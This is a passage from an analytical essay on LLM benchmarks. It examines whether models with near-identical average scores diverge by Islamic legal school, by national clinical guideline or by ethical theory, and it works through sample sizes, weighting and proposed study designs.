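The pair most like P and Q is Gemini and Fanar in English, though Gemini's mean is 3.7 points higher. Gemini leads by 15 points for the Hanafi school but trails by 6 for the Shafi'i, so a Shafi'i user would do better with Fanar despite its lower average. GPT-4o's mean is 9 points above Fanar's, but it is also slightly behind Fanar for the Shafi'i school. Both Shafi'i deficits are small enough to be chance, and Gemini's disappears if partly correct answers count, since it and Fanar then both score 81.

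GPT-4o's range of 19 points in English is about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance even for the widest of six gaps. Atif and colleagues suspect that the web has more material from the Hanafi school than from the others. Another possible explanation is that the answer key may have fewer mistakes for the Hanafi school, because the research team knew that school best and corrected several entries in the dataset. But a better Hanafi key should have helped every model, and Fanar scored no higher for that school than for the Maliki or Hanbali. GPT-4o's range also depends on the language, since it shrinks to 4 points in Arabic even though the English questions and answers are translations of the Arabic ones.

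How even a model's scores look also depends on the pass mark. When partly correct answers count, Fanar's English range rises from 7 to 14 points, while GPT-4o's falls from 19 to 13. The marking is uncertain because GPT-4o graded all the models' answers, including its own. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.77 in English and 0.68 in Arabic, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Near ties among 26 models

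*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) gives many more pairs of systems to compare, since it tested 26 models on multiple-choice questions drawn from an encyclopedia of the four schools. A typical question asks for the Shafi'i position on congregational prayer and includes other schools' positions among the wrong options. Each school has its own questions, so a low score for one school may only mean that its questions are harder.

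Here are three of the near ties.

| Model | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Mean | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 82.2 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 82.2–84.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7 | 79.9 | 87.2 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 79.9–87.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 81.8 | 77.3–84.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 79.4 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 79.4–83.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.0 | 64.8 | 72.8 | 74.7 | 70.6 | 64.8–74.7 |
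| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 74.2 | 70.1 | 67.2–74.2 |

GPT-5 looks like R, with almost the same score for every school, and Gemini 2.5 Flash looks less even. But the percentages imply that each school has only about 180 to 200 questions, so Gemini's 5-point lead for the Shafi'i school is about nine questions, as is GPT-5's lead for the Maliki. If exactly one of the two models is right on a fifth of the questions, the 95% interval for a gap between them is about 6.5 points either way, which is larger than either lead.

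Of the 325 pairs of models, 17 have means within one point of each other. Within those pairs, the largest gap for any school is 6.6 points, between the two Llama models on Maliki questions. Since the 17 pairs give 68 such comparisons, chance could easily produce one gap of that size.

The ranges also look mostly like noise. On average, a model's best and worst school scores are 7.3 points apart. A model that was equally good at all four schools would show an average gap of about 6.3 points on tests this short. Part of the difference probably comes from the Hanbali questions, which seem easier, since 16 of the 26 models did best on them. After subtracting each model's own mean and each school's average difficulty, the remaining differences have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, no more than chance could produce. Real differences of 3 or 4 points could go undetected in these figures, but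 not differences of 20.

Models that score well on one school's rulings tend to score well on the others'. The correlation between Hanafi and Hanbali scores is 0.90 across the 26 models, so the weights hardly matter here. The top model still depends on the school. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest mean and leads for the Maliki and Shafi'i schools, but Gemini 3 Pro leads for the Hanafi school, and three other models beat Gemini 3 Flash for the Hanbali school by what appears to be a single question.

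None of these scores shows what kind of mistake a model made. Abdelaal and colleagues found that models sometimes gave another school's ruling even though the question named the school. They list this as one of three recurring kinds of error but don't count how often it happened. For a Maliki user, a model that falls back on Hanbali rulings poses a different risk from one that invents rulings, even if both have the same Maliki score.

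### Subjects hide more than schools

The overall score in *IslamicMMLU* is the equal-weight mean of scores on three subjects: the Quran, Hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did) and Islamic law. Abdelaal and colleagues chose equal weights because they consider the subjects equally important. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 86.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 averages 86.0, so they are practically tied on the leaderboard.

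| Model | Quran | Hadith | Islamic law | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2 | 85.4 | 84.9 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.6 | 90.8 | 72.7 | 86.0 |

The law score covers 3,200 questions, so a gap of 12.2 points is far too large to be chance. Opus trails Sonnet by 8.4 to 13.8 points for every school, so Sonnet is the better choice for anyone who wants a ruling. These two real systems have equal averages and very different scores, but the average is over subjects, not rival standards.

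*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) covers seven schools, the four main Sunni ones plus the Twelver, Zaydi and Zahiri, but its main results give a score for each of 13 tasks, not for each school. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly tie, at 65.4% and 65.3%, when the prompt contains no worked examples. But GPT-5 is 24 points (five answers) better at comparing two rules, and Claude is 12 points (four answers) better at listing the conditions that a contract must meet.

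The overall score is the plain average of the 13 tasks, which have very different numbers of questions. Only five questions test whether a model can compare schools, so each is worth 1.5 points, while each of the 267 questions about whether a particular book covers a concept is worth 0.03. One more correct comparison would have put Claude ahead of GPT-5. Five questions also give almost no evidence about whether models can distinguish the seven schools the benchmark covers.

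### When the question names no school

*IslamicMMLU* also has 800 questions that measure which school a model favours. Each question asks for the ruling on a matter without naming a school, and its four options give the rulings of four different schools. Abdelaal and colleagues treat every option as valid and exclude these questions from the accuracy scores.

Scoring the same answers against each school's rulings separately turns this into a test with four reference standards. A model's score under the Hanbali standard, for example, is the share of questions on which it picks the Hanbali option. The four shares add up to 100%, so every model that answers all the questions has an equal-weight mean of 25%, whichever options it picks.

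The scores under each school differ. Gemini 3 Flash divided its answers almost evenly, so it scores close to 25% under every school. GPT-5.1 picked the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, so it averages 21.5% under the other three. Models built for Arabic picked the Hanafi option most often, 32–33% of the time. GPT-5.1 and the Arabic models therefore differ in the same way as P and Q, though by less. They have the same mean, but each does better under a different standard.

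GPT-5.1's Hanbali score is 14 points above its average for the other schools, but every question in this set is contested. If only a fifth of the questions were contested, and GPT-5.1 favored Hanbali answers on those to the same degree, the gap would be about 3 points.

Even the 14 points are open to doubt. Abdelaal and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which measures how far a set of counts departs from an even split. After correcting for 26 tests, they found a significant lean only for Claude Opus 4.5, with a statistic of 16.06. But if GPT-5.1 had picked one school on 35.6% of 800 questions, its statistic would have been at least 48. The 35.6% and the 16.06 could both be right if the tests used only about 200 answers, but then the evidence for any lean is much weaker.

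The options can also overlap in substance. One question asks about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. The Hanafi option calls the marriage valid, while the other three give the same practical answer in different words: one says it is invalid, one says it is invalid because a guardian is a "pillar", and one says it is void. A model that picks the Hanbali wording over the Maliki one has given a Maliki user the right practical answer, yet the test counts it as leaning towards the Hanbali school.

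When the questions didn't name a school, the five Arabic models as a group leaned towards Hanafi answers. When the questions did name the school, four of the five did worst on the Hanafi questions. An evaluator who measured only which school the models favoured would get the wrong idea about how well they knew it, and vice versa.

Two systems form a pair like P and Q only if they also lean in different directions. The default to US answers that Mor-Lan and colleagues found would not produce such a pair by itself. If every model leans equally towards the US answer, they all resemble P, and the average hides a problem they share but no difference between them.

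### Medical guidelines from different countries

One example of models with different national strengths comes from medicine. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, collected 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations, and turned 32,155 recommendations into invented doctor-patient conversations. Eight models had to identify the recommendation in each conversation and give the title of the guideline it came from.

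GPT-5 gave the right guideline title 29.7% of the time, compared with 13.2% for DeepSeek-R1, 8.0% for Qwen3-32B and 4.2% for Qwen3-4B. It did better than these three Chinese models in most regions but not for mainland China, so its overall lead of at least 16 points doesn't help someone who needs Chinese guideline titles. The overall figure gives equal weight to each recommendation rather than each region. Canada, the UK and Germany therefore account for 63% of it, and mainland China for less than 10%.

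Tan and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers may have optimised their models better for Chinese guidelines, but language could explain the result equally well. The conversations are in English, German or Chinese, and a model trained on more Chinese text will probably recall more Chinese titles, regardless of its medical knowledge. The regions also differ in their mix of specialties and number of recommendations. Because each model is tested on different recommendations for each region, the scores don't show what it does when two guidelines conflict.

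Spotting the recommendation was easier, and success rates varied less. Their standard deviation across the eleven sources was about 3 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 8 for Qwen3-4B. Some of that variation comes from differences in difficulty and sample size, so the part that comes from knowing some countries' guidelines better than others' must be smaller.

Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, studied conflicts between countries' clinical guidance by examining wrong answers. The test has 142 questions about Australian clinical rules and a single Australian answer key. On a question about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, 8 of 28 models gave an antibiotic dose from another country's guidance. Those eight answers would presumably have been right under that country's key. When the prompt included the Australian guideline, 27 of the 28 models gave the Australian dose.

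Among the wrong answers that could be classified, more matched outdated Australian rules than foreign ones. In July 2026, ten models gave 571 wrong answers, and Epstein could classify 153 of them by source. Of these, 66% matched an outdated Australian rule, 22% matched another country's rule and 12% matched no rule. At least 6% of all the wrong answers therefore followed a foreign rule, and the true share could be much higher because the other 418 are unclassified.

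An outdated rule can also act as a competing standard. Epstein's first answer key for a question on rheumatic fever came from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. Of the 28 models, 8 matched the first key. After Epstein corrected it, 18 models were right, and every model's total moved up or down by 0.7 points.

Two models can also have nearly the same accuracy under one standard but differ in how often they give wrong answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 54.7% and Qwen 3.8 Flash 53.3%, but Haiku declined to answer 20.4% of the questions and Qwen only 0.7%, so Haiku was wrong 24.8% of the time and Qwen 45.9%. This difference matters to patients because a doctor can look up a rule when a model declines to answer, but may not notice when it gives a wrong rule. Epstein ran Haiku through different software from Qwen, which may account for some of Haiku's refusals.

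### Ethical theories

In ethics, a test can specify which theory a model should apply. *MOREBENCH* (2025) includes 150 moral dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories, including act utilitarianism, which judges an act by its total consequences for well-being, and Kantian deontology, which judges it by duties that apply to everyone. Experts in moral philosophy wrote the marking criteria for each dilemma from the point of view of its theory alone. The models were biased toward some theories, particularly act utilitarianism and Kantian deontology, and the paper suggests that common training methods may be responsible.

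Thirty dilemmas per theory is a small sample. If a model's scores on individual dilemmas had a standard deviation of 15 points, its average for one theory would have a margin of error of more than 5 points. Some theories may also be harder than others, since it is probably easier to write clear criteria for adding up consequences than for acting as a virtuous person would.

The main part of the test, which has 1,000 dilemmas, mostly avoids the problem of rival answers by marking the reasoning instead of the conclusion. To check this, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a significant difference. A utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree can both score well under this marking. It works for moral advice, where a user may want to think a question through, but a pharmacist who needs a dose can't use two well-argued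 answers that contradict each other.

### How to find out how common such pairs are

Much of the necessary data probably exists. Abdelaal and colleagues resampled each model's right and wrong marks on individual questions to calculate their confidence intervals, so they must have recorded those marks. If they also kept the chosen options, they could publish a table for each model, with rows for the school named in the question and columns for the school whose ruling the model gave. A model that knew all four schools would have high numbers on the diagonal, while one that fell back on Hanbali rulings would have high numbers down the Hanbali column. Evaluators could then see whether models with the same mean fall back on different schools.

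FiqhQA would allow a more direct test. Its questions and all four schools' answers are public, and its entries record whether the schools agree. Anyone could ask current models the 120 questions without naming a school and mark each answer against all four sets. The results would give the share of contested questions, each model's four scores and how far it leans toward one school. Repeating the test with the school named would separate models that don't know a ruling from those that know it but give another by default.

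A test with separate questions for each school, like *IslamicMMLU*, would have to be much longer. If one model is right and the other wrong on a quarter of the questions, the test would need about 2,100 questions per school to measure, to within 3 points, how much the gap between their scores changes from one school to another. Evaluators should also choose models from developers in several countries, because models trained on similar text are likely to have similar defaults.

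They could then count the pairs whose means are within one point of each other, and calculate the share of those pairs in which the gap between the two models changes by more than, say, 10 points when the standard changes. They would have to include all the near ties, not just the most striking one, because a search through hundreds of pairs will almost always turn up a pair that looks like P and Q.
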